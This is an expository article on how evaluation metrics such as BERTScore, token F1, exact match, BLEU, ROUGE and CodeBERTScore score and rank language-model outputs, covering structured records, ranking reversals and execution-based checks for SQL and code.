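Embeddings apparently keep some information about the size of numbers. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained small networks to recover numbers from embeddings and succeeded to a surprising degree, even with word vectors older than BERT. BERT did worse on large numbers. Given five numbers between 0 and 9,999, a network using BERT's vectors picked the largest 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers suspect this is because BERT splits numbers into fragments, and two similar numbers can be split quite differently. A trained network can recover some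 of the magnitude, but cosine similarity involves no such training and gives no special weight to the part of the vector that encodes magnitude.

### The 2025 study of newer encoders

Encoders newer than BERT might have solved the problem. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 of them, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and six built from large language models. They wrote 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the wrong one gives her 5%. An encoder passes if the question's vector is closer to the right answer's vector than to the wrong one's. The team repeated the test with the numbers written in 17 other formats.

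Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and the older type averaged 51%. Accuracy also depended on the number's format, ranging from 62% for numbers like 0.8 to 50% for four-digit integers, a common length for an invoice total. The best encoder reached 74% on numbers like 0.8. An encoder with extra training on financial text did no better than the model it came from, and Huang and colleagues likewise found that BERTScore gained almost nothing from a finance version of BERT.

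This test requires more of an encoder than a metric does. The encoder has to represent a comparison to place "20%" near "over 15%", while a metric only has to detect that two numbers differ. The questions and answers are also synthetic. A second experiment by the same team comes closer to scoring a record. They wrote 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. They then measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring versions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger encoders they tested. The similarities clustered just below 1, and were more spread out when the team embedded only the numbers. Most encoders also did better on the question test after the team cut the surrounding words. Embedding each value separately should therefore catch more wrong numbers than embedding the whole record, though probably still not enough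 to rely on.

Names have been tested less. *RoMe* (2022), which proposes a rival metric, reports how well several metrics agreed with human ratings after the testers altered the texts. When they swapped names, BERTScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.07 to 0.11, hardly above BLEU's 0.04 to 0.06. When they only made sentences passive, BERTScore reached 0.19 to 0.24 and BLEU stayed below 0.05. These correlations are all weak, but the pattern fits the other evidence. Embeddings do better than word counts when text is reworded, but that advantage mostly disappears when the error is a wrong name.

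### Opposites and small errors

Opposites also occur in similar contexts. People write "the food was great" and "the food was terrible" in the same reviews, and *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) gives this as a reason why the vectors of such words lie close together. In its tests on emotional text, the metrics gave clearly low scores to nonsense translations but did not consistently do so when an error reversed the sentiment. In a record, the equivalent error would be "positive" for "negative" in a customer's rating or a patient's test result.

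The evidence against embedding-based metrics is weaker for negation. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added increasing amounts of error to good texts and checked whether each metric's score fell. One test negated sentences, and they do not list BERTScore among the metrics that failed it. But a metric passes if its score falls at all, and a developer would need a large drop to reject a contract record that changes "may not terminate" to "may terminate".

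*A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson, 2023) tested how often metrics score a clean text above a damaged copy, using summaries of company reports by T5, an older model, with damage at regular intervals. BERTScore gave the clean version the higher score 61% of the time when words were dropped, 63% when neighbouring words were swapped, and 67% when words were replaced with BERT's own guesses. ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, did so 96%, 100% and 99% of the time. Replacing a word with a guess that fits the context closely resembles a model filling a field with a plausible wrong value. The comparison favours ROUGE because the reference summaries were passages copied from the reports and so rewarded exact copying, but the values in many records are copied from a document too.

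### Shared keys and braces

Much of the text in a record is bound to match under BERTScore, because every valid output repeats the schema's field names and the same braces, quotation marks and colons. Suppose that this repeated text makes up 15 of the 20 tokens in a short record. If those 15 match perfectly and the five value tokens average only 0.5 (invented figures), the record still scores (15 + 2.5)/20 = 0.875. One wrong token barely changes the score of a long record. If 199 tokens out of 200 match perfectly and the wrong one finds a match at 0.8, the score is 0.999.

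Research on ordinary sentences suggests that embedding-based metrics would tend to overlook small errors in structured outputs. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) showed that BERT-based metrics are all substantially sensitive to shared words, much as BLEU and ROUGE are. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, found that the metric detects differences in important content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the output resembles the reference in wording or style. A record copied correctly except for one wrong amount is an extreme case of such resemblance.

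There are two remedies. One is to drop the frame and compare only the values, as in *SLOT*. The other is an option that Zhang and colleagues built into BERTScore, which weights each token by its inverse document frequency:

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{\text{number of references}}\right)$$

A token that occurs in every reference has a weight of −log 1, or zero. If all the references follow one schema with required fields, the braces and field names would add almost nothing to the score, and rare tokens would count for more. The option made little difference in their tests on translations, so they left it off for most of their experiments. It might well matter more for records, although neither remedy helps with the similarity between the vectors of 4% and 40%.

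### Crowded scores and the RECOM study

Even unrelated texts score high on embedding-based metrics, so models' scores fall in a narrow range near the top. *YESciEval* (2025), a study of answers to scientific questions, reports a BERTScore close to 0.9 for most models and interprets this as a sign that their answers were semantically close to the references. A reader can't tell whether that is right without knowing what an unrelated answer would score.

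Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RECOM*. They collected questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answer them. They removed every question that any model refused, which left 11,528. The references were people's replies on Reddit, typically 14 per question. As a baseline, they scored each question's replies against a model's answer to a different question.

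The five models averaged between 85.3 and 86.6 out of 100 on BERTScore F1, and the mismatched answers averaged 84.25. A model that ignored the question would therefore have scored about two points below the best model. After rescaling, the models averaged between 19.8 and 26.6, and the mismatched answers averaged 13.8. The gaps are wider because rescaling divides each one by about 0.18, but this increases the noise in the scores by the same factor.

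The cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings was far better at telling real answers from mismatched ones. With the encoder MPNet, the models' answers scored between 28.6 and 29.2, while mismatched answers scored 4.7. Krishnappa and colleagues express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. It was about 2 between real and mismatched answers, which is very large, but under 0.1 between any two models, which is negligible. BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest, and its largest d between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 after the team statistically removed the effect of length.

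The metric that recognised relevant answers could not rank the models, and the ranking from the other metric largely reflected brevity. The paper acknowledges that the five models may not have differed in quality. Nobody had established that they did, and three language models acting as judges barely separated them either. Opinion questions also have no single right answer, unlike the fields of an invoice. But the crowding and the effect of length both come from how the scores are computed, and a developer can check for both on records by running the same test with shuffled references.

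Crowding also makes it hard to choose a cut-off score for correct answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) counts an answer as correct if its BERTScore is at least 0.8, the cut-off that agreed best with human raters on the paper's data. For SBERT similarity, the paper uses 0.4 in some cases and 0.9 in others. None of these cut-offs can safely be reused on another test. Krishnappa and colleagues' mismatched answers averaged above 0.8, and the sentences with 2% and 20% would also score above 0.8.

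### Length, variant and encoder

Length affects the score because precision measures only whether the output's tokens have a counterpart in the reference, so leaving out doubtful material does not lower it. He et al. cut off the ends of news summaries and found that precision rose as recall fell, so F1 did not go down. BERTScore did detect the cuts in a set of translations that had been almost identical to their references. He et al. advise reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight. For records, this matters most when fields are optional, because a model can then omit the difficult ones and still produce valid output.

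A model's rank can depend on which BERTScore variant is used. In the data of Krishnappa and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B came last of the five models on precision and third on recall. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with human judgements of twelve image-captioning systems and found a correlation of 0.888 for recall, 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. They recommend F1 based on translation, where it was the most reliable variant overall. But for five systems translating from Turkish into English, F1 had a correlation of 0.499 with the human scores, below BLEU's 0.657. Switching on the idf weights raised it to 0.826.

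Changing the encoder has similar effects. Krishnappa and colleagues compared five models on cosine similarity, and Mistral-7B ranked last with the MPNet encoder but second with MiniLM, another common sentence encoder. The order changed so easily because the models' scores were only a fraction of a point apart. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve encoders for BERTScore, each with its own best layer, and concluded that no configuration was clearly best. They recommend layer 17 for the encoder RoBERTa-large, but Krishnappa and colleagues used layer 12. Published BERTScores are comparable only if they were computed with the same encoder, layer, variant and rescaling.

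## Why, and how often, do the metrics rank the same models differently?

Exact match, word-overlap metrics and embedding-based metrics all lower a model's score for harmless variants as well as for wrong values, but they deduct different amounts for each. Simple algebra shows when these differences reverse the ranking of two models.

### When two metrics reverse two models

Suppose that a model returns a harmless variant for a share v of its leaf values and a wrong value for a share w, and that the rest match the reference exactly. A metric deducts a on average for each variant and b for each wrong value, from a maximum of 1 per value. The model's average score is then

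$$S = 1 - av - bw$$

Exact match deducts the full point for both a variant and a wrong value, so a = b = 1. An ideal metric would deduct the full point only for a wrong value, so a = 0 and b = 1.

Take two invented models, Fir and Oak. Fir copies the document's wording but misreads it fairly often, so 2% of its values are variants and 10% are wrong. Oak rewords freely but misreads less, with 12% variants and 4% wrong values. The difference between their scores is

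$$S_{\text{Fir}} - S_{\text{Oak}} = a(0.12 - 0.02) - b(0.10 - 0.04) = 0.10a - 0.06b$$

Fir wins if b/a is below 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67, and Oak wins if it is above.

| Metric (illustration) | a | b | b/a | Fir | Oak | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.880 | 0.840 | Fir |
| Token F1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.885 | 0.870 | Fir |
| Embedding-based, lenient on wrong values | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.993 | Fir |
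| Embedding-based, stricter on wrong values | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.979 | 0.986 | Oak |
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | none | 0.900 | 0.960 | Oak |

The deductions for token F1 are averages from the Acme records, where the two variants lost 0.5 and 1 and the wrong total lost 1. Most of the embedding figures are assumptions, but the 0.03 comes from BERTScore, which deducted that much when a revenue increase of 2% became 20%. If a wrong number loses 0.03, the embedding metric ranks Fir higher when the average deduction for a variant is more than 0.018.

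If Oak had fewer variants as well as fewer wrong values, it would win under every metric that deducts anything. So two metrics with fixed deductions can rank two models differently only if one model has more variants, the other has more wrong values, and the break-even ratio lies between the two metrics' values of b/a. Exact match disagrees with the ideal metric whenever one model's surplus of variants is larger than the other's surplus of wrong values. Here, Oak's surplus of variants is ten points and the other model's surplus of wrong values is six.

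Reversals should therefore be most common among models of similar accuracy. If one model had one point fewer wrong values than another but ten points more variants, the break-even ratio would be 10, and a metric that penalized a wrong value five times as much as a variant would still rank the two in the wrong order. Differences in wrong values tend to shrink as models improve, but differences in wording don't necessarily shrink with them.

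The algebra assumes that a and b are the same for both models, but they can differ. Suppose two models return no variants. The first gets 10 values in 100 wrong, each as close to the reference as "50 mg twice daily" is to "5 mg twice daily". The second gets 8 wrong, and those values share no words with the reference. Exact match gives the models 0.90 and 0.92, while token F1 gives them 0.975 and 0.92. More generally, two metrics can rank two models in opposite orders if the models have different mixtures of faults and the metrics penalize those faults in different proportions. Faults also include invalid outputs, missing fields and invented fields.

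### Exact match and token F1 on 5,000 records

Singh and colleagues reported whole-record match, value accuracy and token F1 for the same 21 models on the same 5,000 text records. The questions draw on Wikipedia passages, and the median schema has four fields. Six of the models, with their ranks in brackets, show the range of outcomes.

| Model | Whole-record match | Value accuracy | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
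| GLM-4.7 | 0.526 (1) | 0.830 (1) | 0.884 (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.486 (6) | 0.825 (3) | 0.887 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.459 (12) | 0.809 (8) | 0.876 (5, tied) |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.501 (4) | 0.800 (10) | 0.851 (14) |
| GPT-5 | 0.412 (16) | 0.795 (13) | 0.878 (4) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.376 (21) | 0.693 (21) | 0.752 (21) |

Value accuracy and token F1 rank the 21 models in much the same order. Spearman's rho is 0.91, and the two metrics rank 21 of the 210 pairs of models in opposite orders. GPT-5 is in nine of those pairs, and without it rho rises to 0.97. Whole-record match and token F1 agree less, with a rho of 0.73 and 43 pairs in opposite orders.

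Many of these reversals involve gaps of a few thousandths, which could disappear with a new sample of questions. The gaps between GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview are larger. Gemini leads by 8.9 points on whole-record match, and GPT-5 leads by 2.7 points on token F1. With 5,000 records, the sampling error on a whole-record score near 0.5 is about 1.4 points either way, so the first gap is real and the second very probably is too.

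Exact match and token F1 rank Gemini and GPT-5 differently mainly because of invalid outputs. About 4.9% of Gemini's outputs were invalid, against 1.2% of GPT-5's. In valid outputs, roughly 15% of Gemini's values and 19% of GPT-5's failed to match exactly. Both metrics deduct a full point for an invalid output. Exact match also deducts a full point for a value that fails to match, but on these figures token F1 deducts only about 0.6, because many such values share words with the reference. Invalid outputs, which Gemini produces more often, therefore have relatively more effect on token F1.

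Among valid outputs alone, Gemini scores higher on both value accuracy (about 0.84 against 0.80) and token F1 (about 0.895 against 0.889). These figures are approximate, partly because the benchmark also gives a zero to valid outputs whose paths overlap too little with the reference. But a developer whose software enforces the schema would probably find that the two models rank in the same order on both metrics.

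Whole-record match adds another source of disagreement because it depends on how a model's errors are spread across records. Suppose two models each get 40 values wrong in 100 records of four fields, so both have a value accuracy of 0.90. If one model's errors fall in 40 different records and the other's fill ten records, the first gets 60 records entirely right and the second gets 90. Gemini's invalid outputs are an extreme example of concentrated errors, since all the values lost to an invalid output are in the same record.

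### Why agreement between metrics proves little

A rho of 0.91 might suggest that value accuracy and token F1 confirm each other. Singh and colleagues give examples of values that failed exact match, sorted into errors and differences of form, which allow a rough check of how much token F1 penalises each. The scores below follow the benchmark's normalisation, which ignores case, articles and punctuation.

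| Reference | Output | Singh and colleagues' verdict | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | wrong | 0.57 |
| ISITEK Project | ISITEK | wrong | 0.67 |
| country music artist | American country music artist | wrong | 0.86 |
| around 30 minutes | A bit more than real time | wrong | 0 |
| ISBN: 978-1-118-90210-3 | 978-1-118-90210-3 | same content | 0.67 |
| December 1st | First of December | same content | 0.40 |

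The truncated project name and the bare ISBN get identical scores, though only one is an error. The rewritten date scores lower than the wrong age range. On average, token F1 deducts about 0.48 for the four wrong values and 0.47 for the two variants, so b/a is close to 1, as it is for exact match. Six hand-picked examples are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that the two metrics usually agree because both deduct about as much for a variant as for an error. This could also lead them to agree on the wrong order. For a pair like Fir and Oak, both would rank the model that makes more mistakes higher.

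The models' rankings on schema validity and value accuracy are nearly unrelated, with a rho below 0.1. For example, Schematron-8B ranks third on validity and 19th on value accuracy.

The benchmark also includes 209 records from document images, which the models received as text transcripts. On these records, the rho between value accuracy and token F1 falls to 0.73, and the two metrics rank 44 of the 210 model pairs in opposite order. Gemini-2.5-Flash is joint third on value accuracy and joint 16th on token F1, and about 21% of its outputs were invalid. The smaller sample makes these ranks less certain than those for text.

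All these results are limited by the benchmark's lack of an embedding-based metric. The benchmark also ranks its makers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, which comes fifth on value accuracy for text. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about that model's position, but it hardly affects the reversals between other companies' models.

### BLEU and ROUGE on rebuilt data

*Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of scores that allows a similar comparison for BLEU and ROUGE. Its tests began with existing JSON, XML and tables. Software turned each item into plain sentences stating which value sits at which path, and the models had to rebuild the original from those sentences.

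The team's own content metric works much like value accuracy. It breaks each record into triples of path, field name and value, and divides the triples that the output and the reference share by all the distinct triples in either:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|T_{\text{output}} \cap T_{\text{reference}}|}{|T_{\text{output}} \cup T_{\text{reference}}|}$$

A missing value lowers the score by shrinking the numerator, and an invented value lowers it by enlarging the denominator. The order of fields inside an object doesn't affect the score.

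The paper lists full results for 13 of its 15 models. On 800 nested records, ROUGE-2 ranks these 13 in much the same order as the triple score (rho = 0.82), but BLEU's ranking is only weakly related to the triple score's (rho = 0.27). Llama-3.1-70B ranks first on triples and tenth on BLEU, and Kimi-k2-thinking ranks third and twelfth. On 3,000 tables, rho is 0.84 for ROUGE-2 and 0.24 for BLEU.

The models only had to copy values from the prompt, so they probably rarely varied the values themselves. Layout is a likelier cause. No model scored above 0.52 on BLEU for nested data, although six rebuilt more than 80% of the triples exactly. Common versions of ROUGE discard punctuation, while BLEU usually counts brackets and quotation marks, so models may have lost BLEU points for laying out the same record differently. Changes in field order would also have lowered BLEU.

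BLEU can also penalize an error too little. In one table, a model treated the comma in 20,590.90 as a separator and split the number into two columns, which moved every later value in the row one column to the right. BLEU was 0.957, but the triple score was 0.566.

Zhao and colleagues argue that their metric is better partly because its scores vary far more than those of BLEU and ROUGE. A wide spread makes a ranking easier to read, but random scores would also vary widely, so the spread is not evidence that the ranking is correct. The stronger argument for the metric is that it compares each value with its counterpart at the same path.

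The reversals in both studies, counted from the published averages, are compared below. If two orderings were unrelated, about half of all pairs would be reversed.

| Outputs | Metrics compared | Rho | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, text | Value accuracy, token F1 | 0.91 | 21 of 210 |
| Singh and colleagues, text | Whole-record match, value accuracy | 0.92 | 23 of 210 |
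| Singh and colleagues, text | Whole-record match, token F1 | 0.73 | 43 of 210 |
| Singh and colleagues, images | Value accuracy, token F1 | 0.73 | 44 of 210 |
| Zhao and colleagues, nested | Triples, ROUGE-2 | 0.82 | 14 of 78 |
| Zhao and colleagues, nested | Triples, BLEU | 0.27 | 30 of 78 |
| Zhao and colleagues, tables | Triples, ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 12 of 78 |
| Zhao and colleagues, tables | Triples, BLEU | 0.24 | 34 of 78 |

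### Large changes in score, small changes in order

Changing the metric can change every score a great deal without changing how the models rank. Dwivedi and Soni compared exact and fuzzy matching on 6,400 predictions from two models, four prompts, and four attributes of 200 products. Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.121, while switching from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash under fuzzy matching added only 0.005. They conclude that the choice of evaluation method matters about 23 times as much as the choice of model.

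That is true of the scores, but the models' average ranking is the same under both rules. Averaged over the four prompts, Gemini leads by 0.513 to 0.496 under exact matching and by 0.622 to 0.617 under fuzzy matching. A developer choosing between the two models would pick Gemini either way, though the choice looks much less important under fuzzy matching. The ratio of 23 mainly matters to someone comparing F1 scores from different papers, who may mistake the effect of a lenient matching rule for a better model.

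The order flips for two of the four prompts. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o-mini leads by 0.001 under exact matching and Gemini leads by 0.002 under fuzzy matching. With the prompt that spells out a schema, Gemini leads by 0.003 under exact matching and GPT-4o-mini leads by 0.003 under fuzzy matching. The 95% confidence interval around each score is about ±0.02, so neither flip is evidence of a real difference in ranking.

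Compared with the plainest prompt, a prompt with three labelled examples raised Gemini's F1 by 0.063 under exact matching but by only 0.021 under fuzzy matching. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from the examples under either rule. The examples probably taught Gemini how the benchmark words its answers, which reduced its rate of correct answers worded differently more than its rate of errors. A few examples can therefore move a model up an exact-match ranking partly by changing its wording.

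Of the predictions that failed exact match, 737 (23.2%) passed the fuzzy match. Dwivedi and Soni inspected 50 of these and judged all of them correct. Even if every judgement was right, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among the 737.

Some of the judgements are also questionable. One printed example accepts "Purple and silver" for the reference "Purple", with a similarity of 100. The annotators may have left out a colour, or the model may have added one, and comparing the strings cannot show which. The paper also cites the substantial agreement between the two matching rules (a Cohen's kappa of 0.769) as support. But the fuzzy rule accepts everything the exact rule accepts, so the two were bound to agree on a large share of the predictions, whether or not the extra matches were correct.

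### Output length

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 39 models on several metrics and found much wider gaps between the rankings. Mistral Large 3 came first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B came second and 29th. An *LLM judge*, a language model asked to decide whether an output is correct, scores factual correctness. It breaks the output and the reference into separate claims and checks whether each claim is supported by the other text.

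Dalerci and colleagues traced the gaps to output length. Surplus tokens lowered BERTScore's precision, but the judge reduced long outputs to about as many claims as short ones, so length had almost no effect on its score. The gaps appeared in only six of the 39 models, whose outputs averaged more than three times the length of the references. The two metrics ranked the other 33 models consistently with each other.

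These gaps come from summarisation, which is free text. Extra sentences in a summary may be padding or useful detail, but a record with a fixed schema has little room for either. The gaps are good evidence that the two kinds of metric penalise length differently, but weak evidence about how they behave on JSON.

The benchmark's nearest equivalent to structured output is topic extraction, where a model reads a document and returns a short comma-separated list of keywords. Dalerci and colleagues score the lists in two ways. One is an embedding-based metric that finds the highest cosine similarity for each keyword in both directions, as BERTScore does for tokens. The other uses an LLM judge to decide whether each pair of keywords matches, then lowers the score if the list is too wordy or has the wrong number of items.

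On this task the embedding-based metric and the LLM judge agreed closely (rho = 0.91), and both put Gemma2 9B first. Length was again the main influence. Models with greater relative output length tended to score lower overall (rho = −0.88), and the weakest models returned lists 20 to 60 times as long as expected. Both metrics penalise such lists, so they may have agreed mostly about which models ignored the format. Dalerci and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the verbose models also chose worse topics.

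The seven best models were statistically indistinguishable, so the test is weak evidence of how the metrics rank good models. A schema that limits the number of items would remove the fault that most affects this ranking, and the two metrics might then agree less.

### The scarcity of direct comparisons with embeddings

Very few studies score the same structured outputs by exact match, ROUGE and BERTScore. None of those described here uses all three to rank a set of language models on the same JSON records, so it is unknown how often an embedding-based metric reverses the order of such models. The algebra and the narrow range of embedding-based scores suggest that reversals would be common among models of similar accuracy, but this is a prediction.

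The closest study, *TabReX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025), took 710 tables from fields such as finance and medicine and made twelve altered copies of each. Six copies changed only the presentation, for instance by reordering rows or converting units. The other six changed the facts, for instance by swapping numbers or deleting rows. People ranked the copies by faithfulness to the original, and the study compared their rankings with each metric's.

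All four metrics correlated weakly with the human ranking, with a rho of 0.46 for exact match, 0.42 for chrF (which counts shared character sequences), 0.36 for BERTScore and 0.31 for ROUGE-L. Exact match had a tie rate of 58%, so it often gave two copies the same score. None of the four penalized changed facts heavily enough relative to changed layouts. But a program introduced the faults in these copies, in proportions the team set, and real models may make a different mix of errors. The test also ranks copies of a table, not models, so it cannot show how often metrics would reverse the order of two models.

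*Structuring the Unstructured* (2025), an earlier review of research on turning text into structured data, ranks ROUGE-L differently. It reports that ROUGE-L agrees with human evaluation better than exact match, edit distance or chrF. The results may differ because the tests involved different kinds of fault. ROUGE-L depends on word order, and Anvekar and colleagues deliberately reordered rows and headers in copies that people were likely to regard as faithful. ROUGE-L would do better in a test where models mostly kept the order and varied the wording. If this explanation is right, no single ranking of the metrics holds for all tables.

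In *CT-Eval*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several language models build tables from Chinese encyclopedia articles, then scored each table with exact match, chrF and BERTScore. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo beat the open models on most of the metrics but not all, so the ranking depended partly on the metric. The models are now several generations old, and the comparison includes neither ROUGE nor a check of which ranking was right.

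Evidence from other tasks is only indirect. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) scored language models on open questions from two Greek school examinations. BERTScore again fell in a narrow range, with every model between 64% and 71%, while an LLM judge gave Llama-8B 31% and Qwen3-32B 75% on the same examination. BERTScore also gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer. The judge made mistakes too, sometimes giving a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort.

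*Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) compares token F1 with task-specific checks on 17 models. For instruction-following, a program checked whether each answer met stated constraints, such as those on length and punctuation. For mathematics, it checked whether the answer was the right number. Qwen3 (235B) tied for first on the constraints but ranked 16th on token F1. OLMoE, a small open model, ranked last on both the constraints and the mathematics but fourth on token F1. Across all 17 models, the correlation (rho) between the constraint check and token F1 is −0.17.

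This disagreement is less dramatic than it looks. Token F1 was below 5% for almost every model, partly because many prompts had no reference answer, so ranking models by it produces mostly noise. Madhyastha treats token F1 only as background, ran no significance tests, and did not check the rule-based scores against human judgement.

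## What do the metrics miss when the output can be run?

Most of the comparisons above show that metrics rank models differently, but not which ranking is right. Database queries and programs offer a better check because a computer can run them. Someone who asks a database for the names of a company's sales staff needs the right names, however the query is worded.

### Execution accuracy and unit tests

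*Text-to-SQL* is the task of turning a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Suppose the question asks for the sales staff who still work at a company, and the reference answer is this query:

`SELECT name FROM Employees WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND active = 1`

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, pair it with an equivalent query that has the two conditions in the opposite order:

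`SELECT name FROM Employees WHERE active = 1 AND dept = 'Sales'`

A third query differs from the reference in one token and returns the people who have left:

`SELECT name FROM Employees WHERE dept = 'Sales' AND active = 0`

An invented table lists three employees: Ana (sales, active), Ben (sales, left) and Cara (personnel, active). Each query counts as 12 tokens in the BLEU scores below.

| Query | Exact match | BLEU | Rows returned | Same rows as the reference |
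|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions swapped | 0 | 0.53 | Ana | yes |
| 1 changed to 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Ben | no |

Exact match fails both queries, and BLEU gives the wrong one a much higher score. *Execution accuracy* is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query:

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(\hat Q_i, D_i) = f(Q_i, D_i)\right]$$

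N is the number of questions, f(Q, D) is the result of running query Q on database D, and the Q with a hat is the model's query. Spider and BIRD, two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, score models this way.

For ordinary programs, the equivalent check is a set of *unit tests*, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of a model's n attempts at a problem pass, the estimate for that problem is

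$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@5 of 0.92. Model comparisons normally use pass@1.

Exact match misses most correct programs. Naik (2024) found in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* that GPT-4 solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems, but only 5.5% of its programs were identical to the reference.

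### BLEU and CodeBLEU

Before test sets like HumanEval became common, researchers usually scored generated code with BLEU. CodeBLEU, introduced in 2020, adds three terms that reflect how code works:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The second term is a BLEU score that usually gives the language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The third measures how much of the reference's syntax tree (a diagram of the program's grammatical structure) appears in the output. The fourth does the same for data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. The Greek letters are weights. The last two terms help if a model only renames a variable, but two correct programs can still differ in both syntax tree and data flow.

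*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) compared these metrics with programmers' opinions. Twelve developers graded short Python answers from five models on a scale from 0 to 4. Five models make only ten pairs, so the study added artificial models, made by replacing some of a real model's answers with better or worse ones, for a total of 85. None of the six metrics, which included BLEU and CodeBLEU, reliably identified the model developers preferred when two models' scores differed by less than five points out of 100. ROUGE-L and chrF performed best.

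Asked to join the strings in a list, one model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and gets the list wrong. It still scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU. The study nevertheless defended text metrics for tasks that have no tests, and for weak models that pass almost no tests, since some failing code is much easier to repair than the rest. The models in the study are several generations old, but the metrics have not changed.

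### CodeBERTScore and its replication

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapts BERTScore to code, using an encoder trained further on one programming language at a time. The encoder also takes as input the instruction that the code is meant to carry out, but the metric matches only the code's tokens, excluding punctuation.

The main example in the CodeBERTScore paper is a Java function that finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU gives a higher score to a program that returns only true or false than to one that finds the position with a different kind of loop. CodeBERTScore ranks the two correctly.

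To test the metric more widely, they took programs that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had written for the HumanEval problems in four languages, and measured how well each metric's scores agreed with the unit test results. The figures below are Kendall's tau. METEOR is an older translation metric that gives more weight to recall.

| Language | BLEU | CodeBLEU | METEOR | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
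| Java | 0.481 | 0.496 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| C++ | 0.112 | 0.175 | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Python | 0.393 | 0.366 | 0.418 | 0.422 |
| JavaScript | 0.248 | 0.261 | 0.324 | 0.319 |

CodeBERTScore does better than BLEU in every language, though METEOR is about as good. CodeBERTScore also agrees more closely with the developers' grades from *Out of the BLEU*, with a tau of 0.517, compared with 0.374 for BLEU and 0.470 for chrF.

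CodeBERTScore's advantage over BLEU on unit tests is often small. Zhou and colleagues calculate tau from pairs of answers to the same question in which one answer passes the tests and the other fails. In Python, CodeBERTScore's tau of 0.422 means that it gave the working program the higher score in about 71% of these pairs, compared with about 70% for BLEU. The difference is larger in C++, at 66% against 56%, but guessing would get 50%.

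Naik tested CodeBERTScore on ten language models and two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP (a set of short Python problems). Its scores correlated weakly with whether an answer passed the tests, at 0.16. The correlations for plain BERTScore and simple edit similarity were also weak, at 0.10 and 0.19.

The two studies are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues compared one model's answers with each other, question by question. Naik pooled ten models' answers to hundreds of questions, so an answer's score also depended on the question and the model's coding style. Naik also used the point-biserial correlation, which is designed for a yes-or-no outcome and tends to be lower than a tau that leaves out ties. Zhou and colleagues chose the encoder layer and the weight on recall using HumanEval itself, though they checked the choice on held-out parts of the data. Naik used the ordinary F1. Nobody has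 measured how much of the gap each difference explains.

Naik's result shows that a developer cannot use CodeBERTScore to decide whether a particular program works. It does not show that BLEU is better at judging single answers, because the paper does not report BLEU's correlation at that level.

Averages over whole benchmarks are more encouraging. These are six of Naik's ten models on HumanEval:

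| Model | Problems solved | BLEU | CodeBERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.325 | 0.857 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 65.2% | 0.267 | 0.830 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 48.8% | 0.199 | 0.800 |
| StarChat2-15B | 36.6% | 0.111 | 0.500 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 2.4% | 0.058 | 0.737 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 1.8% | 0.032 | 0.705 |

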